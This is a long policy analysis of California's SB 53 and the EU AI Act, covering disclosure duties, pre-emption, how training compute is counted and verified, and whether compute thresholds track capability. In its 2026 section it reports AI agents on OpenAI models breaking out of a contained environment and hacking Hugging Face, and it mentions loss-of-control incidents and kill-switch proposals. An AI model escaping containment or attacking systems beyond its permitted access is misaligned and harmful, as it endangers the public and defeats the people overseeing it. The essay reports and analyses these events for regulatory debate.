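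SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. They also may not retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a violation of the Act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with it. An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

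SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed this group. California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53, but SB 53 contains few rules about how safe a model must be, so many dangers would not violate it. For example, SB 53 does not protect an engineer outside the safety team who warns the attorney general that a lawful release could kill people.

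### Additional duties of large developers

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how the company manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it reviews those decisions and safeguards before deployment. The company must review the framework at least once a year.

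A large developer's transparency report must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators took part. Normally every three months, the company must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use of its models. It must also give its safety staff an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it.

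Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, however, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of incidents.

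A large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers. A start-up with revenue of $50 million that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations must publish the short transparency report and report incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty if it does neither. If its revenue reaches $600 million in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer in 2028, and the framework requirement and the penalties then apply.

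### A duty to disclose, with few safety standards

SB 53 uses a compute threshold to identify models, but most of its duties concern the company's conduct, and the largest ones depend on the company's revenue. A large developer must explain how it will identify dangerous capabilities and what it will do about them, but the statute does not prescribe any test, safeguard or maximum risk, so the company decides what level of safety to meet. A company could release a model that it considered quite dangerous and still comply, if its framework allowed the release and its published summaries were honest.

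The law turns the promises in a company's framework into obligations. If a framework rules out releasing a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, releasing one is a violation. If it only commits the company to weigh risks against benefits, a violation is much harder to prove, so the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep promises vague. A company can also loosen its framework, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so the public may not see the change for up to a month.

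The main argument for this design is that nobody knows enough to write better rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that acting too early could entrench bad policies and acting too late could leave people exposed. It argues that SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence. Scott Singer, the report's lead writer, also worked on the California expert report, so he is defending an approach he helped devise. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually wary of regulation, also supports mandatory transparency, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

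The argument holds only if the disclosures are informative. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that reporting could become an administrative formality. Moses argues that developers' own risk reports consistently underestimate threats and omit important incidents. If he is right, the state is collecting poor evidence, and only outside evaluation would fix that.

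The table sets SB 53 beside the EU's systemic-risk tier.

| | EU systemic-risk tier | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^25 FLOP, unless the provider rebuts the presumption; or designation by the Commission | More than 10^26 operations; for the heavier duties, also revenue above $500 million |
| Who is bound | The provider that places the model on the EU market | The developer that trains the model or starts to |
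| What it must do | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | Publish a transparency report; report critical safety incidents; protect whistleblowers; if large, also publish and follow a risk framework |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
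| Power to restrict or recall a model | Yes | None in SB 53 |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is several hundred times California's maximum for one violation. A $1 million penalty is unlikely to change such a company's decision about a major release, though the publicity of a lawsuit might.

### How the law worked in 2026

The first prominent test of the reporting rules came when AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Wiener thought the narrower law had been a mistake.

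Under the statute's wording, a hack that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage is reportable only if the model deceived its own developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Yet a report would arguably be most useful after an escape that does little damage, since the same weights may be running in thousands of other places.

On 15 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. He alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but testing a model without adequate safeguards violates the law only if the developer promised better safeguards in its own framework.

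In September, Newsom signed two laws on auditing that the legislature had passed in response to the year's events. SB 813 lets the state certify independent organisations to assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. In *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale counts California as the third state with a law on independent verification, after Connecticut and Virginia. Neither California law requires developers to undergo an audit, according to Moses. A company that chooses to have one can offer it as relevant evidence if someone sues over harm from its AI.

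Newsom then moved back towards the bill he had vetoed, as Kuang (2026) points out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), of 18 September, he told state officials to study four changes:

- placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories of large frontier developers;
- having outsiders verify the documents those companies file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models;
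- widening the definition of critical safety incidents to include the kinds of loss of control that companies had recently reported.

The results came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), his office's summary, recommends that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It also proposes letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Together, these measures would fundamentally change SB 53, because companies would no longer choose the standard they have to meet.

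Newsom's AI safety recommendations have not changed developers' duties, which in December 2026 are still those of the 2025 statute. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). California bills usually take effect the January after they are enacted, and a faster start would normally need a two-thirds vote for an urgency clause.

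### The annual review of the definitions

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an earlier version of the bill gave rulemaking power to the attorney general, but the final version leaves any changes to the definitions to the legislature.

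The Reason Foundation warns that, as training methods improve, a fixed threshold will miss strong new models while still covering weak old ones. Brookings reports a different worry, that the thresholds tempt companies to stay just below 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue. That incentive is probably weak at present, because a company would have to give up capability or income to avoid duties that mostly involve paperwork. The incentive would grow if the legislature attached mandatory testing and shutdown powers to the same thresholds.

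The Department may recommend a different measure as well as a different number, but it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria favor training compute, which does well on all three, much as Heim and Koessler argued.

### Federal pre-emption

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

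Congress has considered broader pre-emption, partly because California's rules have so much influence outside the state. Most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to keep separate safety practices for other states, so Brookings considers SB 53 effectively a national standard. New York (through its RAISE Act) and Illinois have since enacted frontier laws with similar rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

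In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Much of what SB 53 requires might therefore have become federal law, though California could not have enforced its own version. One safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

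A Senate draft in September would override state AI laws, but it would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). SB 53 does not give California the power to block unsafe models.

The Justice Department also has an AI Litigation Task Force, whose targets include California's laws, according to Moses. The task force can only bring cases, so SB 53 stays in force unless Congress or a court displaces it. Neither had done so by December 2026.

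## How is training compute counted, and which versions are one model?

Companies calculate the training compute of their own models, either from the chips they used or from the size of the model and its training data. The two methods usually give similar answers. The harder questions are which computation to count and which versions of a model share a total. The European Commission's guidelines address both. California's SB 53 has one sentence on what to count and largely leaves developers to decide when a changed version needs a new report.

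### Two ways to estimate the total

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines describes two methods. The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

Training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip could perform in theory. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip reaches in practice. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues put utilisation at 20 to 60 per cent for language models.

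The architecture-based method uses a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per training token. It needs no information about chips, so a company can apply it once it has settled on a design.

Take a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The architecture-based method gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Now suppose the company trains this model in 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, on 11,700 Nvidia H100 chips. The Commission's own examples put the peak speed of an H100 at 989 trillion operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, the hardware-based method gives:

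11,700 × 7,776,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The model's training compute is 3.6 times the EU threshold but 36 per cent of California's, so its provider must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55, but SB 53 does not apply to the model. To reach 10^26, the company would have to run the same chips for 250 days, or about 32,500 of them for 90 days.

In practice, the two estimates rarely match this closely. Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommended that providers report both estimates and that the regulator use an average. The study's main text specifies the geometric mean and its annex specifies the harmonic mean, but when the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the choice changes the result by less than 2 per cent.

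The Commission accepts an estimate made by any method, provided the provider believes it is accurate to within 30 per cent and documents its assumptions. For the model above, the true figure could then be anywhere between about 2.5 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, a range entirely within the systemic-risk tier. The margin matters more to a company that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP, because its true total could be just over the threshold.

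Utilisation is easy to get wrong, and a wrong assumption can make the compute total too low or too high. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continuing the training of existing models, applies the Commission's formula to each stage of training separately. Measured utilisation reached 85 per cent in one stage, and the larger model's total was 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2.2 times what a uniform assumption of 30 per cent would have given. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports utilisation of only 21 per cent in pre-training and 8 per cent in a later stage, so an assumption of 40 per cent would have nearly doubled that model's total.

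Both errors would have been far outside the 30 per cent margin, though neither model was close to 10^25 FLOP. Even at 100 per cent utilisation, which is unrealistic for a training run, the chips used in *Thomson* could have performed only 7.1 × 10^23 operations.

The architecture-based method avoids this problem but requires the right parameter count, which for a mixture-of-experts model includes only the active parameters. A model that uses 50 billion of its trillion parameters at a time would need 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. That is less than half the EU threshold, even though its weights file is two and a half times as large as the 400-billion-parameter model's. Erben and colleagues report that a detailed calculation for Llama 3 405B, which includes the extra work for long texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10^25.

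Chips also typically run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever the precision, so a company that trains in 8 bits must use the higher peak speed in the formula. The AI Act refers only to floating-point operations, whereas SB 53 also counts integer operations. A developer that trained partly with integer operations might argue for a lower total in the EU, though the Commission would probably resist, since it wants providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

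### What goes into the total

Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, training compute generally includes the computation used to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Under SB 53, as archived by AGORA, it includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

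| Computation | Commission guidelines (for the 10^25 threshold) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same company | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |
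| Training models whose weights go into a merged model | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Failed or exploratory runs that only taught the staff something | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Does not count | Not mentioned |

Under SB 53, the total "shall include" the items the law names, which leaves open whether other items count. The EU has a second, narrower count for the 10^23 test of whether a model is general-purpose, which includes only the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights.

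**Synthetic data** is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. Generating it can take more compute than the training itself. Suppose 5 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in the earlier example came from another model with 400 billion parameters, and the company kept one draft in twenty. That other model would have generated 100 trillion tokens at about 8 × 10^11 operations each, or 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's rule, the trained model's total rises from 3.6 × 10^25 to about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 does not settle whether California counts synthetic data in the same way. If it does, the trained model is a frontier model; otherwise, it is far below the threshold.

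Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate most synthetic data. They argue that a dataset can be reused to train other models, much like text written by people, and that a company that gets its data from someone else's model may have no way of knowing how much compute went into it. They acknowledge that Recital 111 supports counting this compute, and the Commission followed the recital. The Commission exempted publicly available synthetic data because providers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. A company could therefore lower its total by publishing its synthetic data, though this would also give the data to its competitors.

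**Reinforcement learning** also involves generating text. The model produces answers, a scoring system grades them, and training adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the operations in one common method. Generating the answers takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, checking them against a fixed reference model takes another 2, and training on them takes 6. At this total of 10 operations per parameter per token, 1.5 trillion generated tokens would add 6 × 10^24 FLOP to the training compute of the 400-billion-parameter model.

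Generating training data can take far more compute than training on it. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and about 10^11 to train on it. Erben and colleagues would count the search toward training compute, because the moves were useful mainly for training that program at that stage.

In reinforcement learning, a company typically runs many copies of its model to generate answers for training. The compute used to generate those answers counts as training compute, but compute used to answer customers does not. If the provider later trains the model on those customer conversations, it is less clear whether the compute that generated the model's replies counts. A literal reading of the Commission's rule on private synthetic data would include it, but the guidelines do not discuss this case.

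**Distillation** trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The compute used to train the larger model does not count towards the smaller model's total, but the compute used to run the larger model to produce private training examples apparently does, since those examples are synthetic data.

**Merged models** combine weights from several earlier ones. Erben and colleagues consider a mixture-of-experts model built from ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each. They would count only the largest model's compute, because combining models adds fewer new abilities than the total compute suggests, but they admit that this could let companies hide compute. The Commission counts the compute behind all the reused weights, which is 10^26 FLOP in this example. This makes it harder to stay below the threshold by reusing parts of existing models. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists such reuse among four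 techniques for staying below the threshold, drawing on earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos.

### One pre-training run, one model

A company that has trained a large model usually releases it in several versions. There might be a chatbot, a version with more reinforcement learning for hard reasoning problems, another for writing code, and a compressed one that runs on cheaper hardware. The European Commission treats all of these as one model. On its reading, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and whatever the same provider does with the model afterwards belongs to that lifecycle, whether before or after release. (A separate test applies when another company modifies the model.)

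A provider cannot leave the systemic-risk tier by compressing its model. Storing each of 400 billion weights in half a byte instead of two bytes shrinks the file from 800 gigabytes to 200, but the result is still the model that took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) draws the same conclusion for the lower tier, where a smaller variant is still general-purpose if the larger model it came from met the test.

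The provider must keep the model's documentation up to date and continue assessing its risks as new versions appear. One notification to the Commission should cover the whole family. A new pre-training run produces a new model even if the company keeps the old name, but changing an existing model's name or version number does not.

The rule also gives some providers more time to comply. According to the European Commission, models that were on the EU market before August 2025 keep their August 2027 deadline throughout their lifecycle. A version released in late 2026 therefore has the same deadline if it comes from the same pre-training run as a model already on the market in July 2025. That version might be much more capable than the original, because reinforcement learning and other later training can add a great deal. Such training made up about 20 per cent of the compute for DeepSeek-R1,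 a Chinese reasoning model, according to Erben and colleagues.

At least two cases remain unclear. In one, a company trains several versions separately from the same pre-trained model, and the guidelines do not explain whether to add up the compute used for all of them. Suppose pre-training uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP and each of three versions uses another 10^24. If all three count as one model, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, just over the threshold, although no single version used more than 9 × 10^24, including pre-training.

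The guidelines mention distillation as one of the things that make models hard to separate, but they do not specify when a distilled model counts as a new one. If the company trains a small network from scratch on trillions of tokens, using a large model as its teacher, the small network has arguably had a large pre-training run of its own and is a new model with a much smaller total of training compute. If the company instead cuts down the large model's weights and trains them a little further, the result looks like the same model.

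Erben and colleagues also expect some companies to move towards continuous training, with no clear start or end. A model might then legally remain the same model for years while almost all of its behaviour changed.

California has no lifecycle rule. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model but does not define that phrase. Large frontier developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so they effectively set their own test. Smaller frontier developers do not need a framework, so they do not have to publish a test.

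Under California law, the first release in a family of versions trained with 2 × 10^26 operations clearly needs a report. A compressed version that behaves the same way probably does not. A version with much stronger reasoning should need one, but a developer with a loose criterion could argue that it had only improved an existing model. EU duties continue between releases, which avoids that argument but also means that no particular release requires the provider to publish anything about risk.

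Starting another copy changes nothing under either law, because a copy is neither a new model nor a modified version.

### Checking a declared figure

A regulator can start by checking the provider's own records against each other. The AI Act requires providers to document the compute and time used for training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption, and the Commission can request these records. Figures from the same training run should be consistent. In the earlier example, 11,700 H100s drawing at most about 700 watts each would use up to 18 million kilowatt-hours in 90 days, not counting cooling and other equipment. If the provider declared well under 10^25 FLOP but its electricity records for the run showed 18 million kilowatt-hours, the Commission would have good reason to question the declared compute.

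Small discrepancies prove little, because honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues would treat a discrepancy of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. But a provider with a true total of 3.6 × 10^25 could report a figure below the threshold by understating the total by a factor of less than four. Discrepancies between a factor of two and a factor of ten therefore require judgement and more documents. Consistent records don't prove compliance either, since a determined company could falsify all of them.

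If the Commission uses its power to demand a model's weights, its evaluators can count the parameters exactly, which checks one of the two numbers in the architecture-based estimate. The other number, the count of training tokens, is harder to recover, so they would still need the training logs. The Commission could also look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, but a better training method would produce the same pattern, so this can only identify models to investigate.

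Cloud companies already keep records of customers' chip use and power draw, which provide more independent evidence. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates these records as usable for monitoring now and cites software that identified AI training from such signals with 95 per cent accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested how well this works when a customer tries to disguise the training.

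A developer can get around cloud records by owning its chips, belonging to the same group as its cloud company, or splitting its training between several companies. The records also give only an upper limit on a model's training compute, since the customer might use the chips for other work. Erben and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand records from cloud companies, and that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest that, in the meantime, providers could volunteer their cloud records as proof.

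Meters built into the chips would be more reliable. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, but Ansari considers them easy to tamper with because Nvidia designed them for debugging. He cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough to be useful.

Finding a training run that nobody declared is even harder because there is no figure to check. Regulators could keep a map of large computing clusters or require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must. Biden's executive order included versions of both. Employees may be the best source of information available now, and the AI Act applies the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. For these reasons, Erben and colleagues conclude that comprehensive verification probably won't be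 feasible without further legislation or international agreements.

Regulators mostly rely on what companies tell them about training compute. Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical means of verifying declared compute. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement was about to begin, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Checking compute is only a small part of the unit's work.

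California is less able to check a developer's figure, because SB 53 does not require transparency reports to state a model's training compute and gives no agency a specific power to demand it. A developer that calculates its total as 9 × 10^25 therefore has no duty under SB 53 to tell the state, even if counting synthetic data differently would put the model over the threshold.

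## How well does training compute track what a model can do?

A model trained with ten or a hundred times as much compute as another is very probably more capable, but compute is a poor guide when the gap is only a factor of two or three. It also works best for comparing models of about the same age, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. Over time, increasingly capable models therefore fall below fixed thresholds like 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, even as the number of models above them grows.

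### Evidence that more compute makes better models

Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models in which larger training runs reached lower loss. They also note that compute rose by a factor of about a hundred million in a decade, while language models became far more useful.

But loss only measures how well a model predicts text, and a regulator wants to know whether it can do things such as write malware. The evidence that compute tracks such abilities is weaker. According to Erben and colleagues, compute correlates weakly with performance averaged over many tasks, which is enough to forecast scores on existing benchmarks, but it does not reliably predict performance on any single task. This is probably because a single result depends heavily on whether the training data covered the task and on what the developer did after pre-training. These effects partly cancel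 out over many tasks.

Fine-tuning can make a small model much better at a single task, such as school mathematics, with little extra compute. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to answer 80 per cent of the questions in GSM8K, a standard mathematics test. Fine-tuning on good synthetic data raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45 to 68 per cent, using about 2 per cent as much compute as its original training. Even a model with 125 million parameters reached 63 per cent. These small models still seemed less flexible than larger ones across different subjects. But many of the dangers that worry regulators, such as help with a biological weapon, look more like a single task than average performance across many tasks.

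Epoch AI's method for estimating the training compute of models whose developers disclose little gives an indirect measure of how closely compute tracks benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch fitted a curve relating scores to training compute, then used it to infer a model's compute from its scores. It tested the method on models with known compute, leaving each out of the fit in turn. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.

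Llama 3 70B was trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but its scores matched those expected from 2 × 10^25. Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 and scored as expected from 1.5 × 10^25. Both models are below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP but performed like models above it.

An error of a factor of 2.2 is much smaller than the tenfold gap between the EU and California thresholds, but it could put a model near either threshold on the wrong side of it. Epoch AI used only models at least as compute-efficient as the Llama 3 family, and the error would probably have been larger if it had included older ones. It did not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because the extra computation they use at inference raises their scores.

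### Better training methods

Developers can replace some compute with better data, for instance by removing duplicates and low-quality text. They can also use more efficient architectures or train a small model on the outputs of a large one. If such improvements halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train today could be matched in three years with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is too little to trigger the EU presumption.

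The compute used for notable models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2018, and in 2025 Erben and colleagues judged that it was still rising faster than efficiency. They were not very sure, because the experiments needed to measure efficiency at the largest scales are too expensive to run.

Some capable models already appear to be below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, small reasoning models from 2024 and 2025, probably used less compute than that. Whether they fall outside the systemic-risk tier depends on whether OpenAI derived them from larger models or pre-trained them separately.

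### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Reinforcement learning counts towards both thresholds, but an operation used for it can add much more ability than one used for pre-training. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3 405B in 2024 took roughly 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1 per cent of its pre-training compute. In DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, later stages took a fifth of the compute and improved reasoning out of proportion to that share. That figure covers one model and is nearly two years old, and when Erben and colleagues wrote, no other maker of reasoning models had published a detailed breakdown.

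A company with a model pre-trained on 8 × 10^24 FLOP could add 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, almost a fifth more, and still be below 10^25. Erben and colleagues warn that if the whole industry worked this way, repeatedly improving old models with little extra compute, compute thresholds would stop working. Lowering the thresholds would not help much, because they would then cover many ordinary models without reliably picking out the best. They saw no sign of such a shift in 2025, when developers were still making their training runs larger.

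### More computation at inference

An operator can also improve a finished model's results, without changing its weights or training compute, by using more computation on each answer. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning first, or the operator can run it many times and keep the best result. Suppose a model solves a programming problem once in a hundred attempts on average, and a test program can recognise a correct solution. With 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 95 per cent.

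Even a large increase in the compute used to answer a question is small compared with the compute used in training. A model with 400 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10^14 floating-point operations (FLOP) to write a 1,000-token answer. Using 10,000 times as much compute on one question takes about 8 × 10^18 FLOP. The operator could do that about 4.5 million times before using as much compute as a training run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

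Extra computation only helps if the model can use it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) reproduces results from ARC Prize, which tests reasoning with puzzles, and performance in those results does not plateau when inference compute rises by a factor of 10,000. But according to the paper, a model at the level of GPT-4 probably could not make good use of most of a 100,000-fold increase without substantial further research. In the programming example, extra attempts would not help if the model had no chance of finding the solution, or if nobody could recognise it.

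*Beyond Training* suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute at inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured. If they are even roughly right, a model trained with a tenth of the compute that triggers the EU presumption could do some things as well as a model at California's compute threshold for frontier models.

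### Hooker's critique and the case for a first filter

Sara Hooker concluded in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that current thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, she headed the research lab of Cohere, a company that builds language models. Cohere's primer for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*, draws on her essay.

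She points out that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B with under 5 per cent as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, a growing number of models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model below that size.

These comparisons show less about compute than they seem to, because training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. By Epoch AI's figures, Llama 3 8B used 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies about 15 trillion training tokens. A model the size of BLOOM would use the same compute on about 680 billion tokens. Some of the smaller models may therefore have had as much training compute as the larger models they beat. Still, Hooker is right that better data and methods explain much of the recent progress, and a count of operations doesn't measure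 either.

Hooker also argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. If so, nobody can tell whether 10^25 is the right figure, and she points out that neither the EU nor the US government justified its choice. She adds that some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, occur in models far below either threshold. That is true, but Heim and Koessler never proposed that compute trigger rules on every kind of harm. Her complaint that the rules did not specify which operations to count applies less in the EU now that the Commission has published its guidelines.

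Defenders of thresholds reply that a first filter only has to catch the leading models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still current, accepts that small models sometimes beat large ones. But it argues that the best language models have consistently been those with the most training compute, so new dangers will probably appear in those models first. Erben and colleagues would use the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and say it need not be perfect because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Heim and Koessler call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better "misguided", since regulators can use both.

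I think this is a good answer for the first model with a dangerous ability but a weaker one for the models that follow.

It holds only as long as somebody notices when other developers reproduce the ability with less than 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues expect this spread and would use other legal tools before lowering the threshold. Designation is one such tool, but the Commission must first identify the model and justify designating it, and the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began.

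Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) point out in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that if a risky general-purpose model falls outside the systemic-risk tier, its provider has no duty under the Act to report serious incidents, even if people die. They also object that companies and officials end up arguing about compute instead of risk, and they want the AI Office to reconsider the thresholds. Their project's supporters included Amazon and Microsoft, which the Act regulates.

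### How many models are above each threshold

The most recent model-by-model count comes from Epoch AI, which identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It estimated that only two of them, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, used more than 10^26. It could not rule out that another 22 models also reached 10^25. Epoch AI counts all versions built on one large model as a single model, much as the Commission does. The newest entries in its list date from mid-2025, so the list leaves out more than a year of releases.

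| Model | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Yes | Probably |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Only projections are available for later dates. Epoch AI's extrapolation gives about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a range of 103 to 306, and a median of 81 above 10^26 FLOP.

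Such forecasts are very uncertain. Erben and colleagues' projections of the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide a range to guide decisions about how many evaluators to hire. An official count would be better, and Article 52(6) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of the models in the systemic-risk tier and keep it up to date.

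### Whether to raise or lower the threshold

Training becomes more efficient every year, so a given ability takes less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but the growing number of models is a reason to raise it. If the Commission's evaluation unit stayed at 36 people, 165 models would mean more than four per person. Erben and colleagues add that society may adapt to a once-dangerous ability, for example because defenders gain better tools, which is another reason to raise the threshold.

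A regulator that wants early warning of new abilities should raise the compute threshold as the leading models grow, while one that wants to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability should lower it and accept that many more models will be covered. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities fits early warning better because it compares a model with the most advanced ones.

Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, reviewed twice a year. They argue that 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. But a 10^26 threshold would meet their target of 10 to 20 models only briefly. By Epoch AI's figures, it would have covered two models in mid-2025 and would cover about 30 by the start of 2027. Training compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, which means it about doubles every six months, so the reviews matter at least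 as much as the threshold itself.

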